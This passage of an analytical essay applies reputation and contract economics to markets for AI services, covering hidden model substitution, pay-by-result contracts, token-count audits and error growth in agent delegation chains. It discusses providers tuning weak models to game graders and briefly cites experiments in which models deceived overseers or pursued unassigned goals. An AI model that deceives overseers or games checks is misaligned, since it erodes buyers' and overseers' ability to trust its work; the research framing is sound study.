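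The formula also assumes that buyers never punish an honest provider by mistake. Good providers in the example get 8% of jobs wrong, and a wrong summary from a good model looks much like one from a cheap model. If the buyer checks one job in ten and drops a provider at its first error, it catches a cheating provider on 4.5% of jobs but also drops an honest one on 0.8%. With d at 0.95, the margin needed is about 49, compared with 35 if honest providers made no errors.

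Price competition can remove this margin. If buyers always take the lowest price, good providers undercut each other until the price reaches 70 and m is zero. Each then gains by cheating, whatever the probability of detection, so quality can collapse even if every provider starts out good. In Klein and Leffler's model, buyers prevent this by disbelieving promises of high quality when the price is too low. An agent that sorts by price and takes the lowest-priced offer chooses the one it should distrust. OpenRouter's 1/p² rule has a milder effect, since a provider charging 86 would still get about two-thirds as many requests as one charging 70.

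### When a high price is a good sign

If a provider has to earn a margin to stay honest, a high price can reassure the buyer. With a 10% chance of detection, a provider that charges 86 loses by cheating and one that charges 72 gains by it. A buyer that knows good work costs 70 can work this out. But buyers often don't know providers' costs, and Klein and Leffler accept that a high price may then just mean inefficient production. In their view, this is one reason firms spend money on celebrity advertising and luxurious shops, which they can recover only through profitable future sales. A buyer that sees the spending can infer that the firm has something to lose by cheating.

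*High and Declining Prices Signal Product Quality* (1991) describes another way a price can signal quality. A high price drives some customers away, and each lost sale hurts a low-cost, low-quality seller most. Suppose a weak provider spends 40 on each job and can sell 100 jobs at 50, for a profit of 1,000. Good providers charge 88. If only 20 customers would remain at that price, the weak provider would make 960 by matching it, so it keeps its price low. If 25 would remain, it would make 1,200, so it copies the high price. As more buyers learn about quality in other ways, good providers need a smaller price difference to stand out, and their prices fall.

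A high price does not reliably signal quality if buyers treat any high price as proof of it, because a weak provider then loses too few customers to be deterred from charging it. The signal also fails if good and weak work cost the same to provide, since lost sales would hurt both sellers equally.

The link between price and quality seems to vary across consumer goods. *Brands' quality levels, prices, and advertising outlays* (1996) compared prices with quality ratings for nearly 200 products tested by *Consumer Reports*. The correlation was stronger where brands had more room to differ in quality, and weaker for innovative products and convenience goods. AI services are new but also very varied, so this comparison does not establish how informative their prices are.

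### Why newcomers pay for cheap identities

A bad record deters cheating only if the provider can't get rid of it. Klein and Leffler assumed that a firm caught cheating could not return to the industry under a new name, but on the internet a firm can do this in a few minutes. Friedman and Resnick studied free name changes in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). In their model, people meet at random and either cooperate or cheat, and everyone can see the record attached to each name. If names are permanent, people can cooperate with strangers and punish anyone who cheated last time. This punishment fails when new names are free, because a cheat can come back as a stranger.

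People can still cooperate if those with good records treat newcomers badly for a while. Newcomers accept this because a good record is worth having, and established members don't cheat because they would have to start again as newcomers. This is unfair to honest newcomers, but Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement produces much more cooperation in a large group where people sometimes make mistakes. One alternative is to trust all newcomers and have everyone stop cooperating permanently after the first offence, but then a single typing error would end all cooperation.

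A provider that can return under a new name after being caught loses only what it costs to start again. By the same reasoning, that cost must be at least g/(dx) to deter cheating. In the example, with d at 0.95 and a 10% chance of detection, the minimum is about 316, more than ten times the gain from cheating on one job. Honest newcomers have to pay it too. In Shapiro's model, they do so by selling good work at the price of the worst work until they have a reputation.

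A marketplace could charge an entry fee instead and trust newcomers at once, but Friedman and Resnick point out that this excludes people who expect to gain little from taking part. They also propose giving each person one pseudonym per marketplace that hides their real identity but can never be replaced. In a market for AI services, the pseudonym would have to belong to the operator, because one operator can run any number of agents.

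### When the provider is software

Reputation is weaker when a cheating firm can expand quickly. Klein and Leffler calculated that, at an interest rate of 5%, a high enough price can keep a firm honest unless cheating lets it increase its output by a factor of more than about 20. Beyond that, no price is high enough, because raising the price adds more to the profit from one round of cheating than to the value of staying honest. Few manufacturers could expand that much, but an operator that can copy its agent might, if buyers send enough work. A marketplace could prevent this by limiting how fast a provider's volume grows.

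Copying also makes a false credential more valuable. If passing for a good provider earns 37 extra per job, a certificate that covers 1,000 jobs is worth 37,000 to a weak provider. The provider may then find it worthwhile to fake a test that would be too expensive to fake for one job. An expiry date reduces this gain, but good providers then have to pay for tests more often.

Buyers can learn about software faster than about people. Copies that run the same model with the same instructions should do equally good work, so buyers' experience with one copy applies to the rest. Klein and Leffler describe a similar advantage of franchise chains, whose customers can judge one branch by their visits to another.

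This advantage lasts only until the operator changes the model. Mittal proposes cancelling ratings and attestations whenever the version changes. But nothing ties the version label to the model, so someone would have to detect an unannounced change from the work itself.

Cancelling ratings also makes honesty less profitable. If there is a 10% chance in each period that an update erases a provider's record, d in the margin formula falls from 0.95 to 0.855. With 10% detection, the margin needed then rises from about 16 to 51. A marketplace could reduce this problem by keeping two records. One would track how well the current model works and reset with each update. The other would track whether the operator delivers the model it advertises and would stay with the operator across updates.

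## Contracts that pay for measured quality

Reputation restrains a provider only if the provider expects more business from the buyers it might cheat. A buyer that may never come back can instead use a pay-for-performance contract, which ties payment to how the work turns out. This requires a way to measure the result, such as a set of tests for code or a grader for text. The less informative the measurement is about the provider's choices, the more the buyer has to pay.

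### Why a price per token rewards a cheaper model

When the price per token is fixed, a provider can profit by substituting a cheaper model for the one the customer requested. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) gives the example of a healthcare organisation that wants the most advanced model to summarise its medical notes. The provider earns more on each note if it uses a cheaper model instead.

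Suppose a strong model costs the provider 1.0 per job and passes the buyer's check 90% of the time, while a weak model costs 0.2 and passes 50% of the time. If both write answers of the same length and the buyer pays 1.5 either way, the provider makes 0.5 with the strong model and 1.3 with the weak one. Doubling the price raises both profits by the same amount, so the weak model still earns the provider 0.8 more. In a one-off trade, a buyer therefore can't get better work by paying more per token.

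The strong model also fails one job in ten, so a failed job doesn't prove that the provider used the weak one. Mixing the two models makes the substitution even harder to detect. If the provider sends 5% of jobs to the weak model, its pass rate falls only from 90% to 88%, and a buyer would need to check roughly 1,500 jobs to detect that drop with reasonable confidence.

### The price of not observing effort

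Suppose the buyer pays an amount t when the work passes and nothing when it fails. The provider expects to make 0.9t − 1.0 with the strong model and 0.5t − 0.2 with the weak one. It prefers the strong model if 0.4t is at least 0.8, so t must be at least 2.0. At that minimum, the buyer expects to pay 0.9 × 2.0 = 1.8 for work that costs the provider 1.0.

The buyer pays the extra 0.8 because it cannot observe effort, which here means which model the provider ran. A buyer that could see this would pay 1.0 for the strong model and refuse to pay for the weak one. Without that information, the buyer has to let the provider earn at least as much profit from the strong model as it could make by cheating. At 2.0 per pass, the provider would earn 0.5 × 2.0 − 0.2 = 0.8 with the weak model, so it must earn 0.8 with the strong one too. Economists call this profit an information rent.

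The rent can also stop the buyer from ordering good work. If a correct result is worth v, the strong model adds 0.4v in value and 0.8 in cost, so it is worth using whenever v is above 2. But the buyer must pay 1.8 for good work and only 0.2 for weak work, and the extra 1.6 is worth paying only if v is above 4. For tasks worth between 2 and 4, the buyer orders weak work even though the strong model would add more value than cost.

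This calculation assumes limited liability, meaning that the buyer can withhold payment but can't fine the provider. If the buyer could pay 1.2 for a pass and collect 0.8 for a failure, the provider would expect to receive 1.0 with the strong model and 0.2 with the weak one. These amounts equal what each model costs, so the provider would earn no rent. A staked warranty, in which the provider deposits money that it can lose, works the same way.

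### Contracts as statistical tests

This line of research on AI services began with the 2024 paper by Saig and colleagues. They showed that designing such a contract amounts to designing a statistical test. The buyer looks at a score and asks whether it more likely came from the strong model or a weaker one, and the best contract pays when the test points to the strong model. The lowest expected payment that works is

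cost difference ÷ (1 − FP/TP),

where TP is the chance that strong work passes and FP is the chance that weak work does. In the example this is 0.8 ÷ (1 − 0.5/0.9) = 1.8.

A buyer rarely knows a provider's costs, so the researchers looked for contracts that need only an upper limit on the cost difference. If the buyer in the example knows only that the difference is at most 1.0, it can pay 2.5 per pass. This makes the strong model the better choice for the provider at any smaller difference, but raises the expected payment to 2.25.

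Saig and colleagues used benchmark results for three sizes of Code Llama, an open-weight coding model, to calculate the cost of this safety margin. It added about 15% to the payment on each of two sets of programming problems. The easier set required the higher payment because the smaller models did almost as well on it as the largest one, which made them harder to tell apart from the largest.

With finer scores, the buyer also has to choose between a low average payment and a low maximum. For conversations that a language model graded from 1 to 10, the contract with the lowest average payment, $4.19 per million tokens, paid only for the best scores and paid up to $10.60 for them. Another contract averaged $4.73 and never paid more than $6.16. A provider that dislikes risk would probably prefer the second contract. These figures are rough because the researchers estimated the providers' costs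 from electricity use.

### What a noisy check adds to the bill

In these models, payment by result still works when graders make mistakes, a common objection to it, provided that the strong model still passes more often than the weak one. The mistakes do make the contract more expensive. The following table extends the example. Good work here means work that would pass a perfect check, and the table assumes that a noisy check is wrong equally often on good and bad work.

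| How often the check is wrong | Payment needed per pass | Expected payment | Value of a correct result above which strong work is worth ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 2.0 | 1.80 | 4.0 |
| 10% | 2.5 | 2.05 | 4.6 |
| 25% | 4.0 | 2.80 | 6.5 |
| 40% | 10.0 | 5.80 | 14.0 |

A buyer can afford a check with a modest error rate, but the cost rises steeply as the check approaches a coin toss. The cost is also high when the two models have similar abilities, even if the check is perfect. On one coding benchmark, GPT-5 solved 65% of the tasks and GPT-5 mini solved 59.8% at about an eighth of the cost. By the formula above, a buyer that paid on a single pass-or-fail result would have to pay about 11 times GPT-5's cost to make sure it got GPT-5. It would do better to order GPT-5 mini at its own price. These contracts are therefore most useful where the cheaper model does clearly worse work.

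### A second evaluation when it is worth the cost

A buyer can reduce the noise by evaluating more carefully, but that costs money too. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies buyers that run a cheap first evaluation and then decide whether to pay for a better one. The contract states in advance which first results lead to a second evaluation, what the buyer pays the seller if it stops after the first, and what it pays for each combination of results if it runs both.

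Inspection can use up the entire gain from a trade. In one of their examples, a strong model costs 1 and produces work worth 2, while a weak model costs nothing and produces nothing of value. The first evaluation is uninformative, and the second reveals the model but costs 1. To get the strong model's work, the buyer must spend 1 on inspection and pay the provider 1, which leaves the buyer with no gain. If the buyer could trust the provider, the two would have a gain of 1 to share.

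Random inspection can reduce the cost of checking quality, but it relies on large, rare payments. The buyer could inspect one job in a hundred and pay 100 for each inspected job that turns out well. The provider would still expect to earn 1 per job from strong work, and inspection would cost only 0.01 per job. By inspecting even less often and promising even more, the buyer could bring the inspection cost arbitrarily close to zero. But few buyers could afford such payments, and a provider that almost never got paid would be unlikely to accept.

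The researchers therefore considered two restrictions. In one, the buyer can't commit to a rate of inspection, and in the other, an inspection can only lower the payment. Random checks still help in some cases, but in the one example the paper gives figures for, they reduce the buyer's total cost only from 6.6 to between 6.3 and 6.4. In the example where inspection consumes all the value, random checks don't help if inspection can only lower the payment.

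Finding the best contract can also be hard. Every possible first result adds a decision about whether to inspect, so 30 possible results allow about a billion inspection policies. Saig and colleagues found efficient methods for two kinds of case, both of which assume that better results point towards more expensive models:

- The provider has only a few models to choose from, or the evaluations have only a few possible results.
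- The two evaluations are independent for any given model, as with two random batches of tests, and the buyer wants the most expensive model. The best contract then pays for at most one combination of results.

Outside these cases, the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large instance in a reasonable time. This is true even if the buyer would accept a fixed fraction of the best possible gain. The proof uses a provider with many ways to cheat, each detectable only if the buyer inspects after one of two particular first results. The buyer has to find the smallest set of inspections that covers them all, which is a well-known hard problem on networks. This difficulty does not arise for a buyer dealing with three models and a pass-or-fail check.

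### Tests on question-answering and coding data

Saig and colleagues tried the method on 805 prompts from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general questions, with three older OpenAI models. The first evaluation checked whether an answer had at least 250 characters. In the second, which cost $0.30, a person compared the answer with one by GPT-4 Turbo. An answer from GPT-4o, the strongest model, cost less than half a cent, so one comparison cost as much as 64 answers. The researchers assumed that an answer was worth $2 to the buyer if it won the comparison and nothing otherwise.

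Under the best contract, the buyer paid $0.03 for a long answer without inspecting it, sent short answers to the human judge, and paid $0.47 for those that won. This made GPT-4o the provider's best choice, although only about 11% of its answers were short. The buyer gained $1.00 per question on average, 14% more than with the best non-adaptive contract. The adaptive contract kept an advantage when inspection cost up to five times more or less, and it was strictly better in about 90% of repeated samples of the prompts, with gains of 1.5% to 21%.

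The coding experiment used six OpenAI models' success rates and costs on SWE-bench, in which models fix real bugs. The buyer ran two tests first and could then run eight more. When tests were cheap, the best contract had the buyer run the extra tests if both of the first tests passed. At higher test prices, the buyer ran them only if both failed, and at the highest prices, never. GPT-5 would pass both tests about 42% of the time and fail both about 12% of the time, so running the extra tests after failures costs less. For one assumed test price, the best design was 3 tests followed by 17 more.

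These are calculations from benchmark data, and no provider worked under the contracts. The coding exercise also treated test results as independent. When results on the same work were allowed to be correlated, the contracts stayed simple but became more expensive, because a second batch of tests then adds less information.

### Checks that the provider can game

Gaming is a more serious objection than noise. The calculations assume that the provider picks from a known list of models with known pass rates, but a provider could also tune its weak model to pass more checks without doing better work. If the tuned weak model in the first example passes 80% of checks, the provider earns 1.4 per job with it and still earns 0.8 with the strong model. The buyer would have to raise the payment from 2.0 to 8.0 to reverse this. No payment is high enough if the tuned weak model passes as often as the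 strong one.

The question-answering contract pays up to $0.47 for a short answer and $0.03 for a long one, which gives a provider good reason to shorten everything. An honest provider running GPT-4o would make about $0.046 per question. A provider that told a cheap model to keep every answer under 250 characters would make more if just one answer in ten beat the reference. The buyer would also have to pay for a human judge every time.

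Hidden tests that the buyer draws at random from a large pool are harder to exploit than a rule about length. But for a credence good such as a contract summary, the buyer may have only a grader that responds to fluent prose, which a weak model already writes well. The grader's mistakes would then systematically favour the weak model, so the evidence on noise is of little use in predicting how a contract that pays for measured quality would perform.

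### Buyers who can leave at any time

Most AI services have no fixed end date, and *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) shows that a contract that works for a single job can fail in this setting. Suppose the buyer in the first example pays 2.0 per pass but leaves as soon as one attempt succeeds. The provider then receives exactly one payment, whichever model it uses. The strong model needs 1.11 attempts on average, at a cost of 1.11, while the weak one needs two attempts and costs only 0.4. The provider therefore earns more with the weak model, and a higher payment does not help because it raises both profits equally.

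Some other contracts work only under certain exit rules. If the number of jobs is fixed, the buyer can save money by paying only when all of them pass. For two jobs, a payment of 2.86 is enough, and the expected cost per job falls from 1.80 to 1.16. But if the buyer leaves after the first failure, every relationship ends with a failure and the provider is never paid, so it has no reason to avoid the weak model.

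Velasevic and colleagues propose a single payment at the end, which the provider earns if its whole record is at least as likely to have come from the strong model as from the weak one. In their example, the weak model is five times as likely to fail as the strong one, and the strong model is 1.8 times as likely to pass, so the provider needs about three passes to make up for each failure. If the buyer leaves after the first success, the provider earns the payment only when the first attempt works. With a payment of 2.0, the provider then makes a profit of 0.69 using the strong model and 0.60 using the weak one.

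The provider bears more risk under this contract, since an honest one sometimes misses the threshold by chance and gets nothing. The buyer can loosen the threshold, but then it has to offer a larger payment. The buyer also needs enough bargaining power, alone or together with other buyers, to set the terms. Most people and agents that buy model access today accept the provider's standard terms.

### Misreported token counts

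When providers charge per token, they can misreport quantity as well as hide quality. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same text can be divided into tokens in several ways. A model might produce "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could report four tokens, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much for a word that looks the same to the buyer.

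Price competition makes overreporting tokens more tempting. A provider could advertise a price per token 20% below its rival's, report 25% more tokens, and earn the same amount per answer. A buyer that ranks providers by price per token would choose this provider and save nothing.

One safeguard would be to make providers disclose how likely the model was to produce each token, so that implausible divisions of the text into tokens stand out. Velasco and colleagues proved that finding the longest plausible division is NP-hard, but a simple shortcut still let a provider running a small Llama model overcharge by up to 11.2% when the model's settings allowed unlikely tokens, and by 0.28% under the strictest settings tested.

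They therefore propose charging per character. To remove any gain from misreporting, a text must cost the same however the provider divides it into tokens. Since it could be divided into single characters, its price must equal the sum of the prices of its characters. A provider that charges $10 per million tokens, with an average of four characters per token, could charge $2.50 per million characters and keep about the same average profit.

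Under per-character pricing, profit would vary from answer to answer because the provider's costs still depend on tokens. In tests with the same Llama model, between 92% and 94% of answers remained profitable. The answers that lost money had fewer characters per token than average, as non-English text often does, so providers might charge more for some languages or serve them less willingly. Charging per character also doesn't stop a provider from making its answers longer.

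### Auditing the count

The character count is also of little use when the buyer can't see the text. Many providers bill for a model's intermediate reasoning but show the buyer only a summary of it, as *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) describes. *CoIn* (2025) proposes a way for third parties to verify the number of hidden tokens, and found that they often outnumber the tokens in the answer by more than ten to one. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) says an audit should also check whether the hidden tokens contributed to the answer, since a provider could add useless reasoning and still count it correctly.

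*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) presents an audit for visible text that compares each token count a provider reports with the number of tokens the model would normally use for the same text. The auditor starts a score at 1, raises it when a count is suspiciously high and lowers it when a count is low. The auditor flags the provider if the score passes 20, which an honest provider has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching. In simulations, the audit caught dishonest providers within about 70 answers and never flagged an honest one.

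The auditor needs access to the model's token probabilities, which is easy to get for open-weight models but would probably require regulation for proprietary ones. *Token Inflation* (2026) found that audits of token counts can fail even when providers disclose more information, if they control the evidence.

Counting a model's output honestly isn't enough either, because a provider can secretly make the model write more. In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that such hidden changes could make answers more than ten times longer while reducing accuracy by only about two percentage points on average. They also built a test that needs only a service's answers. It flagged 7 of 15 commercial services, but the researchers stress that this does not prove deliberate inflation. None of the four services selling GPT-4o mini was flagged, so differences between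 models may explain part of the result.

Paying by result removes the reward for padding, because extra tokens then cost the provider money and earn it nothing. But it also gives the provider a reason to use too few tokens. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) analyses this problem for a provider that secretly chooses both a model and a number of reasoning tokens, and receives a share of the result's value. Accuracy rises with more tokens but levels off, and the provider stops when its share of the next small improvement no longer covers the cost of another token. Based on figures for a three-billion-parameter Llama model solving mathematics problems, cutting the provider's share from 100% to 50% would reduce its reasoning from about 800 tokens to 660 and its accuracy from 78% to 74%.

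A low share of the value also leads the provider to pick a worse model. Sreenivas and Larson calculated that it would switch from a one-billion-parameter Llama model to a larger one, at four times the cost per token, only if it received at least 37%. A simulated provider that learned by trial and error switched at 41%. For a pair of DeepSeek models the calculated threshold was 73%, and for one other pair even the full value was not enough. These thresholds assume that the buyer can verify results for free, so a buyer that has to pay for verification would keep even less.

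## How hidden quality builds up when agents delegate to other agents

An agent that sells a service can hire other agents to do part of the work. It then becomes a buyer too, and finds quality as hard to judge as its own customer does. Mittal extends the contract-review example to a chain in which the planner asks agent A to list a contract's obligations, A has agent B summarise the clauses, and B has agent C resolve the cross-references. The table adds made-up prices.

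| Agent | Receives | Pays | What it sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | – | 10 cents to A | The whole contract, A's card and A's list |
| A | 10 cents | 4 cents to B | The planner's request, B's card and B's summary |
| B | 4 cents | 1 cent to C | A's request, C's card and C's answers |
| C | 1 cent | Nothing | B's request |

Suppose C attaches a liability cap to the wrong indemnity. B writes this into a fluent summary, A copies it into the list, and the planner sees the task marked as completed. B could have caught the mistake by tracing the reference itself, but it paid C to avoid that work. The planner may not even know that B and C exist. Information also gets lost as each agent delegates to the next. The planner knows which party its client is, but C may receive only a few section numbers.

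### How errors multiply along a chain

If every step has to be right and the agents' errors are independent, the chance of a correct final result is the product of the agents' success rates. Three agents that are each right 85% of the time produce a correct result about 61% of the time (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85). In Mittal's simulated market without verification, the success rate was 55%. A chain of five agents at that rate would be right about 5% of the time.

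Agents that share models or training data do not make independent errors. The table shows how much the result can change if their errors overlap more or less than chance would predict. The last column assumes independent errors and a check at each link that catches half of them.

| Chain | Independent errors | Least possible overlap | Greatest possible overlap | Independent errors, half caught and corrected |
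|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three agents at 85% | 61% | 55% | 85% | 79% |
| Five agents at 55% | 5% | 0% | 55% | 28% |
| Five agents at 92% | 66% | 60% | 92% | 82% |

When agents in a chain tend to fail on the same contracts, multiplying their success rates underestimates the chain's reliability. If all three agents fail on the same 15% of contracts, the other 85% still come out right. But the shared mistakes are harder to catch, because a checker that runs a similar model is likely to accept them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found both shared successes and shared errors when nine models judged the same 1,000 items. All nine were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one unanimous failure. The panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges.

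Adding judges does little to fix this. A common estimate is that n judges are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges, where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check labels for online shopping data, measured a correlation of 0.36, so its 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. At that correlation, no panel of any size could be equivalent to more than 2.8.

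Using different models reduces shared errors somewhat. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that changing the model family, prompt or training seed did not remove shared errors, and its ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Part of that correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

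In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had built them. Models used as judges overrated weaker models because they accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves. A strong intermediary that uses its own model to check a cheap supplier could overrate that supplier for the same reason.

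### What a check at each link adds

If a check catches a share v of an agent's errors and someone corrects them, the agent's success rate rises from r to 1 − (1 − r)(1 − v), according to Mittal's formula. When v is one half, an agent's success rate rises from 85% to 92.5%, and the success rate of a chain of three such agents rises from 61% to 79%.

The value of v depends heavily on the checker. A checker that caught 85% of errors would raise the chain to 93%, while one that tended to miss the same errors as the agent and caught only 40% would raise it to 75%. The formula also leaves out the cost of checking and the good work that a check wrongly rejects.

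Mittal compares a five-agent chain that is right 5% of the time with one that uses tested providers and checks and is right more than 80% of the time. Most of that gain comes from using better providers. Replacing the weak agents with good ones raises the success rate from 5% to 66%, and adding checks then raises it to 82%. Adding checks but keeping the weak agents raises it only to 28%.

Real agents sometimes repair each other's mistakes, which the product formula leaves out. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, inserted errors into six arrangements of agents, including a sequence, a vote and a debate. Accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when all agents that read the shared input received a factual error, but by about 2 to 4 points when only one agent did. In the second case, the other agents still had a clean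 copy of the input, whereas C in the contract chain may have nothing to compare its instructions with.

Yu and colleagues also tried to trace faults to the agent that caused them. Their method found the right agent in 77% of cases, against 43% for a simpler method that looked only at local changes. Yu's method relies on measurements of each agent's work, which someone running the whole system can collect but the first buyer in a commercial chain usually cannot.

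### What an intermediary gains by buying cheaper work

In the earlier example, good work costs 70 and weak work costs 40. If A has agreed to deliver a job for 80 and delegates it at cost, it keeps 10 by buying good work and 40 by buying weak work. A has as much to gain from buying weak work as a provider has from secretly switching models. Buying weak work is harder to detect, because A may run the model it advertises and would then pass an audit of that model.

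Even an honest A may deliver weak work if it pays B 70 for something that cost B only 40 to produce. The planner cannot tell whether A cheated or B cheated A.

The planner often will not know that B exists. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, warn that users may be unaware of the outside products, providers and data their agents depend on. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, note that an agent may not want its client to know who its supplier is. One likely reason is that the client could then hire the supplier directly. *Operational Agency* (2026) cites a warning that there is no way to determine when an agent has created a sub-agent. Resellers of model access already form such chains.

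Paying for results gives an intermediary a reason to care about quality, but it becomes expensive as the chain grows. In the previous section's example, a buyer dealing directly with the provider had to pay 2.0 per pass, an average of 1.8 per attempt, to get the strong model (cost 1.0, pass rate 90%) instead of the weak one (cost 0.2, pass rate 50%).

If the buyer hires A and A passes the whole job to B, A has to offer B the same contract the buyer would offer B directly to get strong work. Strong work then costs A 1.8 on average, and weak work costs it 0.2. If the buyer pays A an amount t per pass, A prefers strong work only if 0.9t − 1.8 is at least 0.5t − 0.2, which requires t to be at least 4.0. The buyer then pays 3.6 on average for work that costs 1.0, and a second intermediary would raise this to 7.65. The payment rises because each agent whose choice the buyer cannot see needs its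 own profit to stay honest. Deposits could reduce these payments, as they do in a direct trade.

In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) tested whether language models respond to such incentives. In a two-agent game, a model could give up points to uncover a danger in the other agent's task. At one setting, a check was worth 1 point to the pair, but the checking model gave up 0.45 points, 0.10 as a fee and 0.35 in lost reward. Checking was therefore worthwhile for the model only if it received at least 45% of the shared point.

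GPT-5.6 Sol and Nemotron-3 Ultra never checked when their share was just below the break-even level and almost always checked when it was just above. Claude Opus 4.8 checked 46% of the time when checking lost it money, and Fable 5 did so 98% of the time, although both understood the payoffs. Fable 5 was less willing to check at a loss when the other agent was also a language model instead of a script, and it had almost stopped checking by the time the fee reached 0.15. Buyers therefore can't rely on a model to check at a loss. In a paid chain, the model may not even make the decision, because the operator keeps the savings and can write the rule for choosing suppliers into ordinary code.

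### The principal-agent account

In what economists call a principal-agent problem, a principal hands a task to someone who knows more about how the work is going and may want something different. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that principal-agent theory also applies to a supervising AI agent and the agents it delegates to, provided that there is information asymmetry between them and their goals conflict.

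They give several reasons for the first condition. Each agent works from its own instructions and documents, and the supervisor can't work out an agent's behaviour from its model's parameters. An agent may also reveal only part of its reasoning, or give an explanation that doesn't match how it reached the answer. A supervisor could try to read every document and intermediate step, but this might take as much work as the task itself and involve more text than the supervisor can handle at once.

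Rauba and colleagues address the objection that better technology could let supervisors see everything. They argue that monitoring will remain costly and that there would be little reason to delegate if it were free. The second claim is too strong, because a buyer might still delegate to save time or to get a skill it lacks, but the first is enough for their argument.

For the second condition, they rely mainly on experiments in which models deceived their overseers or pursued goals nobody had given them. How far these results apply to ordinary use is open to dispute, and Tomašev and colleagues say most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda. In a market, however, goals can conflict without any such behaviour, because A's owner gains from a higher margin and the planner's owner gains from better work. Tomašev and colleagues also expect the problem to change once agents act for different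 people and organisations.

Critics might also doubt that language models pursue their own advantage consistently enough for economic theory to apply. Rauba and colleagues answer that developers train models to optimise objectives, so the assumption may fit models better than it fits people. Malenfant's results support this for some models but not others. The theory applies more reliably to the firms that operate the agents.

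### Agents that belong to one firm

When one firm owns every agent in a chain, it doesn't profit when one agent passes weak work to another. The firm can also read the logs and replace a model that does badly, but it may still know little about what each model can do. *Competence-Aware Orchestration for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tests each model on 48 problems, twelve in each of four subject areas, ordered from easy to hard, and uses the results to assign roles.

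Delegation can fail even when the agents have no conflicting interests. Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, found that delegating search tasks gave no consistent gain in accuracy. When a task needed information the delegating model lacked, delegation could make results much worse, while the same model did much better if it used the search tools itself. Requests became distorted as they were passed down, and agents lost information when passing results back. *SwarmBench* (2026) compared ten models as supervisors and found that they were better at dividing and assigning work than at combining the results.

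In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran 260 combinations of models, tasks and arrangements with matched computing budgets. Groups of agents did about as well as single agents on average, but the best arrangement improved results by 81% on financial analysis and the worst reduced them by 70% on a planning game. In the game, groups split a task that one agent could finish in three steps and used much of their computing budget on messages.

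In the same experiments, errors grew by a factor of 17.2 when agents worked separately and by a factor of 4.4 when a coordinator reviewed their work. But this measure of error growth did not significantly predict performance once the researchers accounted for other differences, such as efficiency. The coordinated agents also used almost four times as many tokens as a single agent.

A bad result from a commercial chain is therefore weak evidence that anyone cheated, because the same chain might have failed even if all its agents had been honest and had the same owner.

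### Who answers for the work

Several recent works propose ways to assign responsibility along a delegation chain, but nobody appears to have tested them on paid agents with different owners. Tomašev and colleagues describe a framework but report no trials of it. Mittal studies chains with checks only in simulation, and assumes what share of errors the checks catch.

In the framework by Tomašev and colleagues, liability follows the contracts. The planner has no agreement with C, so it holds A responsible for the whole job, A seeks compensation from B, and B seeks it from C. Each agent also checks the work it bought and passes a signed report up the chain with the result. The planner then has to judge how well A checks its suppliers, perhaps with help from an outside certifier. However, an intermediary that bought cheap work has good reason to sign a favourable report.

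*RAILS* (2026) would require a new signed obligation at every handover. An agent's permanent record would cover its choice of subcontractors as well as its own work, so hiring a careless B would damage A's record. The obligations would also make subcontractors visible, but only if agents register every handover, and an agent that secretly uses a cheaper supplier has no reason to register it.

Other proposals pass restrictions down the chain. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that terms two organisations agree on must reach each of their agents, and that responsibility depends on whether anyone authorised the delegation. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes permissions that limit what an agent may do and how many further handovers may follow. A limit of one handover would let A hire B but stop B from hiring C.

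*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) proposes rating a delegation chain by its weakest member, which stops a highly rated agent from passing work to an unqualified one. This rule is sensible for permissions but would overstate accuracy. If three agents are each right 85% of the time, their chain would be rated at 85%, but it would be right only 61% of the time if their errors are independent.

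Payment could also wait until somebody has checked the work. Tomašev and colleagues suggest holding the payment in escrow, along with a deposit from the provider. The buyer could challenge the result within a set period by putting up a matching deposit, and a panel would settle the dispute. If the buyer discovers an error after that period, the provider keeps the money but its reputation suffers. This arrangement suits code better than contract summaries, whose mistakes may surface only when the parties go to court. Tomašev and colleagues propose dividing work into parts that someone can check, but it may not be possible to divide a legal judgment that way.

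For long chains, Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a person for new authority. Accepting liability protects the buyer only as far as the provider can afford to pay. Tomašev and colleagues also accept that simple, low-stakes jobs may have to skip such procedures because they would cost more than the job is worth. C's one-cent answer would probably be one of these jobs, even though a mistake in it can spoil the whole review.

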